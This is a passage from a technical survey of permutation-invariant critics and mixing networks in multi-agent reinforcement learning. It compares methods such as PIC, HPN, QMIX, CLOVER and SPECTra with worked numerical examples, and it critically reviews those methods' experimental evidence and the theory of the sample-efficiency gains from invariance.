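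### Graph attention and later comparisons

Graph attention limits each agent's weighted average to its neighbours in a graph. *HGAP* (Lin and Lee, 2024) treats the entities an agent observes as a graph and uses graph attention in the policy network. The network is designed to be both invariant and equivariant, so it can consider relations between entities without depending on the order in which the observation lists them. Like SPECTra, HGAP applies these ideas to the networks that choose actions.

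STACCA, a method by Sinha and colleagues, uses graph attention in its critic. It controls networks in which a local change can spread far, as in an epidemic. The critic first passes each agent's state through a shared encoder and several graph attention layers, which let neighbours exchange data. Full self-attention then connects every pair of agents directly, because a graph network has to pass distant signals through many intermediate agents, and each step compresses them. A learned weighted average combines the results into one vector for the whole network, from which the critic estimates V. Renumbering the agents doesn't change the estimate, provided the graph's connections are renumbered to match.

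Sinha and colleagues report that their method, STACCA, substantially outperformed MAPPO and every reduced version of itself in epidemic control and rumour spreading. The gap to MAPPO can't be attributed to the new critic alone, because STACCA also uses a new policy network and the counterfactual advantage. Garrido-Lestache Belinchon and Kedziora's comparison has a similar limitation. Their method beat MAAC in simulated football on measures such as win rate, but it also lets the agents exchange information while they play and adds a training term that encourages different roles.

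Two other studies varied how a network weights its inputs, though neither did so in a critic. *Relational Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railway Markets* (2026) found that agents learned more slowly when data about train services were combined into each agent's observation with equal weights rather than learned attention. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), which studies fairness when some agents behave selfishly, policies with attention did better than those with pooling, but the pooling policies had a smaller training budget. A recurrent network, which reads its inputs in sequence, was competitive in easier settings and erratic in the hardest one. The paper therefore credits adaptive weighting in general and presents attention as its most stable form.

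## What other ways are there to remove the effect of order?

Pooling and attention make a critic invariant by changing its layers. Other methods keep an ordinary network. They shuffle the list of agents, sort it, or average the network's output over different orderings, or they give each agent input weights that depend on its features instead of its position in the list. Some algorithms also learn a separate Q-value for each agent and combine these values in a mixing network, but the mixing network can make the team value depend on order again.

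### Training on shuffled copies

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Augmentation*, kept MADDPG's MLP critic and changed its training data. Their shuffle trick applies the same permutation P to every part of a recorded experience:

(o, a, r, o′) → (Po, Pa, Pr, Po′)

Shuffling the agents also reorders the rewards r, because each agent in MADDPG can have its own reward. If the agents belong to different groups, the method shuffles them only within their group. A game with two agents on each side has 2! × 2! = 4 valid orderings, so each record produces three new records.

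The algorithm updates the networks on the original records and then on the shuffled copies. This takes more computation but no extra simulation. In cooperative navigation, three copies raised the training time per 1,000 episodes from 103 to 127 seconds, and 31 copies raised it to 300.

Shuffling pushes the critic towards invariance through the loss. Suppose two orderings of a situation have the same correct value y. If the critic's two predictions have mean m and differ by g, the sum of their squared errors is

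2(m − y)² + g²/2.

The second term penalises any dependence on order. The critic q = 3x₁ − x₂ predicts 1 for (2, 5) and 13 for (5, 2), and the correct value for both is 7. The mean of the two predictions is already correct, so the summed squared error of 72 comes entirely from the gap of 12 between them. One gradient step on the average of the two squared errors, with a step size of 0.01, changes the weights from (3, −1) to (2.82, −0.82) and the predictions to 1.54 and 12.46. Each step shrinks the gap by 9%, so it takes 51 steps to bring it below 0.1.

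Once this small critic has equal weights, it is invariant for every team, but shuffling makes an MLP critic only approximately invariant. The MLP critic's gap between orderings shrinks in the situations it trains on but may stay large in others, and a few shuffled copies cover only a tiny part of the 3,628,800 orderings of ten agents.

Shuffling has one advantage over an invariant architecture when agents follow different policies. MADDPG's target depends on the actions that the current policies would choose in the next situation. If the algorithm computes these actions after shuffling, the shuffled copy is a valid record of the other arrangement, with its own correct target. In the earlier two-step example, where only agent 1 habitually pushes, the target is 1.95 when agent 1 is on the left and 1 when agent 2 is. An MLP critic can learn both values from shuffled data, but an invariant critic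 without identity tags must give both arrangements the same value. When the actions are computed after shuffling, the method requires only that the task's rewards and transitions are symmetric. Methods that copy an observed return to every ordering, as *MASkillBlender* does, also need symmetric policies.

### Averaging over every ordering

Any critic f becomes exactly invariant if a program runs it on every ordering of the agents and averages the results:

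f̄(x) = (1/n!) Σ f(σx), summed over all permutations σ

Reordering x only rearranges the terms of the sum. For q = 3x₁ − x₂, the average of the two orderings is

[(3x₁ − x₂) + (3x₂ − x₁)] / 2 = x₁ + x₂,

which is the symmetric critic with equal weights.

Running the network on every ordering takes too much computation for all but the smallest teams. Three agents need six passes through the network and ten need 3,628,800, so one batch of 1,024 records with ten agents would take about 3.7 billion passes. *Set-to-Sequence Methods in Machine Learning* (2021) reviews versions that need less computation, which use a few chosen orderings, short groups of elements or random samples.

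*Janossy Pooling* (2018) develops a version of averaging over orderings in which the network receives only the first k agents of each ordering. All (n − k)! orderings that begin with the same k agents in the same order give the same output, so the average needs only n!/(n − k)! different terms.

| Agents | All orderings | Ordered triples (k = 3) | Ordered pairs (k = 2) | Single agents (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
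| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 720 | 90 | 10 |

*Janossy Pooling* proves that each increase in k lets the average represent more functions. For two agents, for example, no sum of one-agent terms equals x₁x₂, but a pairwise term can. If another network processes the sum, as in Deep Sets, one-agent terms are enough to compute the product, because the sums of x and x² determine it. Wagstaff and colleagues showed that with such a network and a wide enough summed code, k = 1 is enough to approximate every invariant function. A larger k may still make some functions easier to learn.

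Averaging over orders requires little computation when a function takes only two agents as input. Some methods build the team's value from a payoff for each pair of agents. Two of these, DCG and CASEC, compute each payoff in both orders and take the average, as Hao, Hao and colleagues (2023) note in *Boosting Multiagent Reinforcement Learning via Permutation Invariant and Permutation Equivariant Networks*.

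Random sampling averages the critic's output over a few random orderings instead of all of them. For agents at 2 and 5, q = 3x₁ − x₂ returns 1 or 13 depending on the order. The full average is 7, so a single sample is always off by 6. An average of 100 samples is still typically off by about 0.6, and this noise enters the temporal-difference target if the algorithm uses the sampled average to compute it.

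With one random ordering per record, sampling during training amounts to the same thing as shuffling the data. If every ordering has the same target y, then

average of (f(σx) − y)² = (f̄(x) − y)² + variance of f(σx) across orderings.

Training therefore reduces both the error of the full average and the spread around it. The methods differ only in how they compute a value when the program needs one. Ordinary shuffling uses a single pass, while a sampled average uses several to cancel some of the remaining order dependence.

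### Sorting the agents

An exact method that takes much less computation is to sort the agents by a fixed rule, such as left to right, before an ordinary MLP processes them. Every ordering of the same team then produces the same sorted list. If two agents tie, the program has to compare their other features. Agents that tie on every feature are identical, so their order doesn't matter.

However, sorting can make the critic's output jump when an agent moves only slightly. Suppose agent A is at position 0.49 with 10 units of fuel, and agent B is at 0.51 with none. Sorted by position, the input is (0.49, 10, 0.51, 0). If A moves to 0.52, the input becomes (0.51, 0, 0.52, 10), so the two fuel entries swap. If the critic counts the first agent's fuel twice and the second agent's once, its output drops from 20 to 10.

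An MLP can avoid this jump only by learning to give both fuel arrangements the same value when the positions are equal. With sorting, the MLP therefore has to learn the symmetry only at the boundaries where the agents' sorted order changes.

*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) proves that no ordering rule can make the list of agents change continuously with their features when there are two or more agents with two or more features each. If each agent has only one number, the sorted list does change continuously.

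A case with two agents shows why. They stand at opposite ends of a stick, and each agent's features are its two coordinates. The stick slowly makes a half-turn, so the agents swap positions. They never meet, so a rule without jumps has to keep listing the same agent first, which reverses the order of the positions in the list. But the unordered team is the same as at the beginning, so the rule should produce the same list.

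The paper also considers averaging over a smaller set of orderings that depends on the input. With equal weights, only the average over all n! orderings is guaranteed to preserve continuity. Smoothly changing weights avoid this restriction, and the paper constructs weighted schemes whose number of orderings grows only polynomially with the number of agents.

In the fuel example, the critic could evaluate both orderings and take a weighted average of the outputs. The weight on the order A, B could rise linearly from 0 when A is 0.2 to the right of B to 1 when A is 0.2 to the left. A's move from 0.49 to 0.52 would then change the output from 15.5 to 14.75, instead of from 20 to 10.

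Sorting into a standard form remains attractive despite the jumps because any ordinary network can process the result. *LexiCan* (2026), a point-cloud method, gives this as the advantage of standard forms. It cites lexicographic sorting (by the first feature, then the second, and so on) as an example that is exact but discontinuous.

Hao and colleagues tested sorting the units in each agent's observation by type and then by distance in four StarCraft scenarios. Compared with a fixed order, this helped slightly in two scenarios and hurt in the other two. They suggest that frequent reordering made learning unstable, because the same unit could appear in different positions and be processed with different weights. Distance also doesn't account for features such as health. These tests changed the networks that compute each agent's action values, so they are only indirect evidence about critics.

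*API* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of their work, learned the sorting rule instead. A network scored every unit for every place in the list, and the program filled the places one at a time with the best-scoring unit still available. This left two problems. Identical units had to go to different places, where different weights were applied to them, and a unit's place could change when the other units changed.

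### Choosing weights from an agent's features

The 2023 paper avoids places altogether. In the first layer of an ordinary MLP, each place j has its own weight matrix Wⱼ, and the layer computes

z = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₘWₘ.

Here xⱼ is the record in place j, written as a row of numbers, and the list can include opponents and other objects as well as agents. If two records are swapped, each is multiplied by a different matrix, so z changes.

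The Dynamic Permutation Network (DPN) keeps a set of m matrices, but a small selection network chooses one for each record from the record's own features, so a record gets the same matrix wherever it is in the list. Two records can also share a matrix, which was impossible with the learned sort. However, the choice is discrete, so a small change in features can switch the matrix and make the output jump. The program also adds random noise to the choice during early exploration, so DPN is strictly invariant only after this phase ends.

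The Hyper Policy Network (HPN) generates a new matrix for each record instead of choosing from a fixed set. Its input layer is

z = Σⱼ xⱼ W(xⱼ),

where W is a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. If a record has d numbers and z has h entries, the hypernetwork outputs d × h numbers and the program arranges them as a matrix. The rest of the original network then processes z as usual.

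This layer's output is invariant because every record passes through the same function, x → xW(x), before the sum. The output is also continuous in the records if the hypernetwork is continuous. The extra computation can be large. In cooperative navigation with three agents, each record has 18 + 5 = 23 numbers, so for a code of 64 entries the hypernetwork must generate 23 × 64 = 1,472 weights for every agent in every situation.

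For agents' own networks, Hao and colleagues add an output layer that works in a similar way. It generates the weights for an action such as "attack unit 3" from unit 3's features, so reordering the units reorders the action values. A critic that outputs a single value for the team doesn't need this layer.

### Why HPN is still a Deep Sets network

HPN's input layer has the Deep Sets form with φ(x) = xW(x). For records with a single number, a hypernetwork that outputs W(x) = (1, x) gives

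φ(x) = x(1, x) = (x, x²),

the same code that distinguished the teams {1, 4} and {2, 3} earlier.

The converse also holds, except when a record is all zeros. For any φ and any nonzero record x, choosing W(x) = xᵀφ(x)/|x|² gives xW(x) = φ(x). HPN always gives an all-zero record a zero code, but adding a constant feature of 1 to every record removes this exception. HPN and Deep Sets can therefore represent the same functions if their networks are flexible enough.

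Hao and colleagues argue that Deep Sets has limited capacity because all records share one encoder, and cite Wagstaff and colleagues' 2019 paper in support. But the limit in that paper concerns the width of the summed code, and HPN also sums codes of limited width. The criticism is more justified when the Deep Sets encoder is a single shared matrix W, because Σ xⱼW = (Σ xⱼ)W, so the result depends only on the sum of the raw records. A deeper encoder φ doesn't have this weakness.

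HPN's advantage must come from how it builds φ. HPN multiplies a record's features by weights that depend on the same features, which makes squares and products easy to express. An encoder with ReLU layers has to approximate x² with straight-line segments.

A small experiment in the paper's appendix tests this directly. Two agents each have a whole number from 1 to 30, and the networks have to predict the product x₁x₂. There are 900 ordered pairs but only 465 unordered ones. The final mean squared errors were:

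| Model | Treatment of each number | Error |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with shuffled copies | Weights depend on the place in the list | 1,495.55 |
| Deep Sets | One shared encoder | 1,401.23 |
| DPN | A matrix chosen from a limited set | 119.54 |
| Self-attention with pooling | Attention between the two numbers | 49.12 |
| HPN | A matrix generated from the number | 6.34 |
| DPN with a lookup table | A separate matrix for each of the 30 values | 0.37 |

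The best model in the table is also a Deep Sets network. Its φ is a lookup table that can assign any code to each of the 30 numbers. The experiment therefore shows that a richer encoder helps, not that the Deep Sets form is limited.

The size of the errors supports this reading. Pairs with the same sum can have very different products, such as 1 × 30 = 30 and 15 × 16 = 240. If all 900 pairs count equally, no function of x₁ + x₂ alone can have an error below about 1,492. The Deep Sets model did only slightly better, as if its encoder had preserved little more than the sum. With φ(x) = (x, x²), the second network could have computed the product exactly from the two sums.

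The target also favours HPN because a product is easy to recover from sums and squares. A value that depended on whether two agents were within a certain distance might give a different ranking.

### Which HPN versions change the critic

HPN can replace the input layer of a critic, a policy or an agent's own Q-network, so not all of its results are about invariant critics. HPN-MADDPG applies it to the centralised critic. Each record contains one agent's observation and action, as in PIC, and Hao and colleagues report that this critic outperformed PIC in cooperative navigation.

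HPN-MAPPO is less clear because neither version of Hao and colleagues' paper specifies which network HPN replaces. MAPPO trains separate actor and critic networks, as Yu, Velu and colleagues explain in the supplement to *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. The 2022 version of Hao and colleagues' paper mentions both invariance and equivariance, and equivariance matters for attack actions, so the actor probably changed. The critic may have changed too. HPN-MAPPO's better results therefore can't count as evidence for an invariant critic.

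Most of the StarCraft experiments use HPN in the agents' individual Q-networks, so they also need a way to combine the individual values into a team value.

### From individual values to a team value

In value-decomposition methods, each agent i has a network that computes Qᵢ for its possible actions. A mixing network combines the values of the chosen actions:

Q_tot = f(s, Q₁, …, Qₙ)

Training fits Q_tot to the team's reward with the same kind of temporal-difference loss as a critic. After training, the agents need only their individual networks, so the mixing network has much the same role as a centralised critic.

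The simplest version is the value-decomposition network (VDN), which adds the values:

Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ

If all agents use one network q, this becomes Σ q(oᵢ, aᵢ), which is a Deep Sets function without a second network. The sum is the same in any order, as long as the observations themselves don't contain lists in a fixed order. If the agents use separate networks, the sum generally depends on their order, for the same reason as in MAAC.

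A sum can't represent every team value. Suppose two agents in the same situation earn 1 if both push a box and 0 otherwise. VDN must assign each agent 0.5 for pushing and 0 for waiting to be right when both push and when both wait. It then predicts 0.5 when only one agent pushes, although the correct value is 0.

QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network. Hypernetworks generate that network's weights from the global state s (*Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer*, 2025). The mixing weights cannot be negative, so raising one agent's Q-value never lowers Q_tot. If each agent chooses the action with its own highest Q-value, their joint action therefore also maximises Q_tot. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) revisits this constraint but still builds on the QMIX architecture.

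QMIX can solve the box example. If pushing has an individual value of 1 and waiting has 0, the mixing network can subtract 1 from the sum and replace a negative result with 0. The output is then 1 when both agents push and 0 otherwise.

### Why QMIX depends on the order

QMIX's hypernetworks are ordinary MLPs. They usually receive the global state as a fixed-order vector and output a fixed-order vector of weights, with separate entries for each agent index.

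Two agents are enough to show the effect. Agent A is at position 2 and has Q = 1, while agent B is at position 5 and has Q = 3. Let the state be the list of positions (x₁, x₂), and let the hypernetwork give weight x₁ to the first agent and 2x₂ to the second.

| Order | Weights for A and B | Team value |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 and 10 | 2 × 1 + 10 × 3 = 32 |
| B, A | 4 and 5 | 4 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 19 |

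Nothing about the team has changed, but its value has fallen from 32 to 19. If the hypernetwork instead used the same rule for every agent, such as setting each agent's weight equal to its position, the team value would be 2 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 17 in both orders.

For this reason, HPN-VDN is invariant to the order of the agents but HPN-QMIX is not, as Park and colleagues point out.

### A hypernetwork applied to each agent

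*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* repairs the mixer by running the same hypernetworks separately for each agent. Its method, CLOVER, is for agents that exchange messages over unreliable radio links. Agent i's neighbours are the agents whose messages it has received. Starting from zᵢ = Qᵢ, each layer computes

zᵢ′ = σ( Wᵢzᵢ + ξᵢ × the mean of the neighbours' z )

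where σ is an activation function. The weights Wᵢ and ξᵢ are the absolute values of the outputs of two hypernetworks. Both receive the global state s joined to agent i's observation. After the last layer, the mixer adds the agents' codes and a small network with non-negative weights turns the sum into Q_tot.

If the global state stays the same, relabelling the agents reorders their Q-values, observations, generated weights and connections in the same way. The codes zᵢ therefore move with their agents, and the final sum doesn't change. As in QMIX, the mixer's output also never decreases when an agent's Q-value rises, because no step multiplies a Q-value by a negative weight.

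The paper treats the global state s as a shared vector that does not change when the agents are relabelled. That is true if s contains only landmarks or pooled data about the agents. If s lists the agents in index order, a complete relabelling changes s and therefore every agent's generated weights. Suppose agents A and B are at positions 2 and 5 and have inputs of 1 and 3, and each agent's weight is its own position plus the first position in s. Listing A first gives weights of 4 and 7 and a total of 4 × 1 + 7 × 3 = 25. Listing B first gives weights of 7 and 10 and a total of 7 × 1 + 10 × 3 = 37. Pooling the agents' data before adding them to s would remove this dependence on order.

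The paper also states that its mixer can represent every function that a QMIX-style mixer can, and others besides. This claim conflicts with the mixer's invariance. QMIX can represent Q₁ + 2Q₂ even when both agents have the same observation. If those agents exchange no messages, CLOVER generates the same weights for both, so it can't represent that sum. CLOVER adds functions that depend on who received whose messages, but it excludes functions that depend on the agents' places in the list. That exclusion is desirable when the agents are interchangeable.

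In an ablation with five training runs per setting, CLOVER's mixer did better than QMIX's. With four agents searching for prey on a ten-by-ten grid, the team took 19.7 steps with CLOVER's mixer and 21.4 with QMIX's. In a tree-felling task with five agents, the average returns were −8.6 and −10.1. But only CLOVER's mixer used the communication graph, which the paper mainly credits for the improvement, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of invariance.

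### SPECTra's attention-based mixer

Park and colleagues' method, SPECTra, generates the mixing weights with attention, using a hypernetwork modelled on the Set Transformer. Each agent's part of the state provides a query and a key. The weight between agents i and j is the absolute value of the dot product of i's query and j's key, summed over attention heads after scaling. For m agents this gives an m × m matrix W, and the first layer computes

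H = ReLU(qW + b),

where q is the row of individual Q-values. The biases b come from a learned seed vector and the agents' keys, so there is one bias per agent.

Relabelling the agents changes q to qPᵀ, W to PWPᵀ and b to bPᵀ. Since PᵀP is the identity matrix,

qPᵀ PWPᵀ + bPᵀ = (qW + b)Pᵀ.

The hidden values H therefore move with their agents, as they should.

The second layer doesn't work as printed. The paper gives its hypernetwork the same output sizes as the first layer's, an m × m matrix and m biases, so the layer would produce m numbers instead of one team value. The layer needs one non-negative weight per agent, generated in the same equivariant way, and one bias that doesn't depend on the agents' order. Adding up the m outputs would also work.

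If we set each agent's query, key and second-layer weight equal to its position, and leave out the scaling and biases, the mixer with the first of these corrections gives the same value for agents A and B in both orders.

| | Order A, B | Order B, A |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Rows of the weight matrix | (4, 10) and (10, 25) | (25, 10) and (10, 4) |
| Hidden values | (34, 85) | (85, 34) |
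| Second-layer weights | (2, 5) | (5, 2) |
| Team value | 34 × 2 + 85 × 5 = 493 | 85 × 5 + 34 × 2 = 493 |

CLOVER does not use attention because a softmax can break the rule that raising one agent's Q-value never lowers the team value. If the attention scores depend on the Q-values, a higher Q-value for one agent can reduce the weight on another. SPECTra avoids this problem because its weights depend on the state instead of the Q-values.

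To test the mixer, Park and colleagues kept SPECTra's agent networks and compared its mixer with QMIX's in ten-against-eleven SMACv2 battles for each of the game's three races. One sentence in the paper describes the comparison model differently, but the list of settings and the paper's conclusions both indicate that it used QMIX's mixer. SPECTra's mixer performed better, which Park and colleagues attribute to invariance. They report only smoothed learning curves, without final scores.

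Replacing the mixer changed more than its symmetry. SPECTra's mixer generates its weights with attention instead of MLPs, and its hidden layer has one unit per agent, compared with 32 units in QMIX. It is also smaller, with parameter counts from ten-against-ten battles with two of the races implying about 24,000 parameters for SPECTra's mixer and 79,000 for QMIX's. The ablation is good evidence for the new mixer as a whole, but any of these differences could explain part of the gain. A cleaner test would add a code for each agent's place in the list to SPECTra's mixer, which would remove the invariance and leave the rest of the design almost unchanged.

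## Does an invariant critic learn from less experience?

In most direct comparisons, teams with an invariant critic collected more reward than teams with an MLP critic after the same amount of experience. The gain ranged from almost nothing with three agents to several times the reward in some larger teams. Part of the gain probably comes from differences between the networks other than invariance.

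Researchers can measure sample efficiency by fixing the amount of experience and comparing rewards, or by fixing a target reward and comparing how much experience each method needs to reach it. Most of the experiments on critics fix the amount of experience, which can hide a real difference. The rewards end up nearly equal if there is enough experience for the slower method to catch up, or so little that neither method learns much.

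### The PIC experiment

Liu and colleagues trained MADDPG with three critics: an MLP, the same MLP with the agents shuffled in its training data, and PIC. All policies were two-layer MLPs with 128 units per layer. Training lasted 60,000 episodes of 25 or 50 steps, or 1.5 to 3 million steps in total, and they report five runs with different random seeds. To confirm that their baseline was sound, they compared their version of MADDPG with the official code, and it did about equally well.

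The scores below are for cooperative navigation. Each is an average over 10,000 test episodes, 1,000 for each of the last ten policies in training. The rewards are negative because they are penalties for distance, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Agents | MLP critic | MLP critic, shuffled data | PIC | Cut in penalty, PIC against plain MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −362.7 | −361.8 | −356.0 | 2% |
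| 6 | −3,943 | −4,025 | −3,383 | 14% |
| 15 | −6,490 | −6,280 | −1,999 | 69% |
| 30 | −20,722 | −21,205 | −11,363 | 45% |
| 100 | −128,100 | −128,024 | −71,495 | 44% |
| 200 | −502,349 | −509,963 | −436,215 | 13% |

Liu and colleagues summarise the improvement as about 15% to 50% in all tasks, but their results vary much more. They tested homogeneous teams in 15 settings, and only three of the gains over the plain MLP critic fall in that range. In cooperative push, where the agents move a large ball to a landmark, PIC cut the penalty by 9% to 28%. The gains were far larger in predator-prey, where slow predators earn rewards for catching faster prey. The reward rose from 3,983 to 10,139 with 15 predators and from 19,894 to 99,391 with 100. With 30, the MLP critic's team had a negative score and PIC's team scored 6,662.

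The gain with three agents is small because they have only six orderings, and an MLP critic can learn a lot about all of them in 1.5 million steps. The fall to 13% with 200 agents may mean that 60,000 episodes were too few for either critic. Liu and colleagues write that PIC learned the desired behaviour in large teams while MADDPG developed no useful strategy. A 13% smaller penalty with 200 agents is weak support for that claim, especially without a random policy's score for comparison.

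### A mislabelled significance test

Liu and colleagues tested whether the differences in cooperative navigation could be due to chance. They label the test as a comparison between PIC and the MLP critic. The differences they report, however, match the MLP critic with shuffled data:

| Agents | PIC minus plain MLP | PIC minus shuffled MLP | Difference in the test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
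| 3 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 560 | 642 | 642 | 0.00004 |
| 15 | 4,491 | 4,281 | 4,280 | 0.00003 |
| 30 | 9,359 | 9,842 | 9,841 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 56,605 | 56,529 | 56,529 | 0.003 |
| 200 | 66,134 | 73,748 | 73,747 | 0.048 |

The result for three agents is not significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. For 6 to 100 agents the mistake hardly matters, because the two baselines scored about the same. It could matter for 200 agents, because that result only just passes the threshold and the plain MLP critic scored about 7,600 points better than the critic used in the test.

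The p-values also suggest that some methods had fewer than five runs with the largest teams. The test statistic for 100 agents is 17.3, which would give a p-value below 0.0001 with five runs per method. The reported p-value is 0.003, which implies that at least one method had at most three runs. For predator-prey with 100 agents, a statistic of 7.44 and a p-value of 0.071 imply that one method had only two runs. At that p-value, the fivefold gain is not significant by Liu and colleagues' standard, although a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

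### Is the invariant critic more accurate?

PIC also had a lower training loss than the MLP critic, and the ratio between the two losses grew with the number of agents. Liu and colleagues conclude that PIC's value estimates are much more accurate in large teams. This may be true, but the loss is an indirect measure of accuracy because the targets come partly from an older copy of the critic, so the loss measures how consistent the critic is with itself.

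The loss also depends on the size of the rewards. With 15 agents, the penalties of the MLP critic's team were 3.2 times as large as those of PIC's team. If both critics had the same percentage error, the MLP critic's squared loss would still be about ten times as large. Comparing each critic's estimates with the returns its team later collected, as in the *TABX* experiments, would settle the question.

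A further comparison shows that invariance alone does not explain all of the gain. Liu and colleagues tried versions of PIC that connect each agent only to its two or six nearest neighbours. These critics still ignore the order of the list, because the connections depend on the agents' positions. The scores are for the best policy from each method, with 15 agents:

| Task | MLP critic | PIC, 2 neighbours | PIC, 6 neighbours | PIC, all agents |
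|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | −6,394 | −2,162 | −2,059 | −1,978 |
| Cooperative push | −2,536 | −2,370 | −2,270 | −2,226 |
| Predator-prey | 4,416 | 3,014 | 3,163 | 10,239 |

In cooperative navigation, the version with two neighbours achieved 96% of the full improvement. In predator-prey, both neighbour versions did worse than the MLP critic, even though they were invariant and the MLP critic was not. The predators' value probably depends on how the whole group surrounds its prey, and a critic can learn this more easily if every agent's code draws on the whole team.

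### Why shuffling the data did little

Shuffling should give an MLP critic some of the same benefit, because it trains the critic on several orderings of each situation. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, shuffling improved the final score in seven of the 15 homogeneous settings and lowered it in eight. In cooperative push, it lowered the score at every team size.

One reason is that training can cover only a tiny share of the orderings. Fifteen agents can be ordered in about 1.3 trillion ways, and the experiment recorded at most 3 million steps. The multiplication test by Hao and colleagues has two agents and so only two orderings, but the MLP with shuffled copies still did no better than a network that uses only the sum of the two numbers, so coverage is not the only problem. The MLP had apparently learned to treat the agents alike but lost most of the other information.

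Shuffling the data makes the critic's task harder because the same number of hidden units has to fit more varied inputs. Any remaining dependence on order also adds noise to the temporal-difference targets. An invariant network avoids both problems because it gives all orderings the same value from the start.

Hao and colleagues had similar trouble when they applied shuffling to QMIX in four StarCraft scenarios. Shuffling helped in one scenario, which they attribute to the many additional updates on the shuffled copies, but training collapsed in the other three. The shuffled data also trained the networks that choose actions, so this experiment was harsher than a test of the critic alone. Liu and colleagues don't mention additional updates, and their MLP critic may have had fewer updates than it would have with Ye and colleagues' method.

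### What statistical theory predicts

Theorists have worked out the gain from invariance for a simpler problem, in which a model learns a fixed function from independent examples. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, start with a result that holds for any predictor f. Let f̄ be the average of f over all orderings of its input. If the true function is invariant and every ordering is equally likely in the data, then

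error of f − error of f̄ = average of (f(x) − f̄(x))²

where the errors are mean squared errors on new data. The right-hand side is zero only if f already ignores order, so averaging always helps a predictor that doesn't. For q = 3x₁ − x₂ and agents at 2 and 5, each prediction is 6 away from the average, so averaging lowers the squared error by 36.

For linear models, Elesedy and Zaidi calculate how large the gain is. Suppose that each of n agents has one number, drawn from a normal distribution, and that a standard least-squares fit learns one weight per agent from M examples. The targets contain random noise with variance σ². If M is greater than n + 1, averaging the fitted model over all orderings reduces its expected error by

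σ²(n − 1) / (M − n − 1).

With ten agents, 50 examples and σ² = 1, the ordinary fit has an expected error of 10/39, or 0.26, beyond the unavoidable noise. Averaging reduces this error by 9/39, or 0.23, which is nine tenths of it. The factor n − 1 is the number of weights that the symmetry makes unnecessary, since an invariant linear model uses the same weight for all n agents.

A model that fits only this one shared weight needs about six examples to match the error the ordinary model reaches with 50. This reduction is roughly eightfold, far smaller than the number of orderings of ten agents (3,628,800), because the ordinary linear model has only ten weights and doesn't have to learn each ordering separately.

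More flexible models can gain much more. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, study a method that predicts a value from the recorded values of similar examples. Very wide neural networks behave like this method under some conditions. For sets of n elements, making the method invariant has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by n!. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

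Their bound on the error is proportional to

(σ² / (M × n!))^(s/(s + d/2)),

where d is the total number of input features and s measures how smooth the true function is. For three agents on a plane, d is 6. If s is also 6, the exponent is 2/3, and the sixfold gain in effective data reduces the bound to 6^(−2/3), or 30% of its previous value. The exponent is the same with and without invariance, because reordering the agents doesn't reduce the number of features. Invariance therefore makes each example worth more, but the error still falls slowly when agents have many features.

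*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows, for similar methods, that invariance always helps, but that the gain approaches n!, the number of orderings, only as the number of examples grows. With limited data, the gain can be much smaller. Intuitively, a small dataset supports only a crude, smooth estimate, which has less order dependence to remove.

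A neural critic probably lies somewhere between these cases, because it is more flexible than a linear model but carries over some of what it learns from one ordering to another. The theorems also assume independent examples and a fixed target. A critic's examples come from consecutive steps of the same episodes, its targets move as it learns, and the policies it helps train determine which situations it sees next. The theory gives good reason to expect a gain, but we can't use it to predict the size of that gain in reinforcement learning.

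### A convergence theorem for invariant networks

Li and colleagues prove a result for reinforcement learning itself. Their algorithm, mean-field proximal policy optimisation (MF-PPO), treats the team as a sample from a large population of identical agents. Its critic and policy are both Deep Sets networks that average over the agents.

1. Train the critic on the current policy with T temporal-difference updates.

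2. Make actions with high Q-values more probable, with a penalty for moving far from the old policy.

Without the limits of a neural network, the second step would give

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(Q(s, a)/υ),

where υ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that two actions each have a probability of 0.5 and Q-values of 1 and 0. With υ = 1, the better action's probability rises to 0.73. With υ = 2, it rises only to 0.62. The algorithm trains the policy network to approximate this result.

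The theorem states that after K rounds, the best policy so far falls short of the optimal return by at most a constant divided by (1 − γ)√K. It assumes that the rewards are bounded and that the agents' states are not too concentrated in a few places. It also assumes realisability, which means that the critic's family of networks contains the true Q-function of every policy the algorithm could produce. The networks must be very wide. There must also be many agents, because the algorithm uses the team to estimate the population's distribution.

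Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The sufficient number of agents grows as K³, so it rises by a factor of 64. The number of updates per round also rises by a factor of 64, so the total number of critic updates rises by a factor of 256. The critic has to be 16 times as wide and the policy network up to 4,096 times as wide.

Li and colleagues describe a large team as a blessing because the error from estimating the population shrinks as the team grows, so their theorem offers little for a team of three. They prove that an invariant actor-critic method can reach the optimum at a known rate, with an amount of experience that doesn't grow with the team. The theorem doesn't compare invariant networks with ordinary ones, so it doesn't show that an MLP critic needs more experience. The polynomial count of unordered situations, a separate result, suggests that it would.

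### The same comparison with equal parameter counts

Li and colleagues' experiments are more informative about critics than the theorem is. They compared a Deep Sets critic with an MLP critic, PIC's graph network and a version of the mean-action critic, with five runs per method. In cooperative navigation, the Deep Sets critic learned faster or reached a higher reward than all the others with 6, 15, 30 and 200 agents. It also did best in cooperative push. They report learning curves but no table of final scores.

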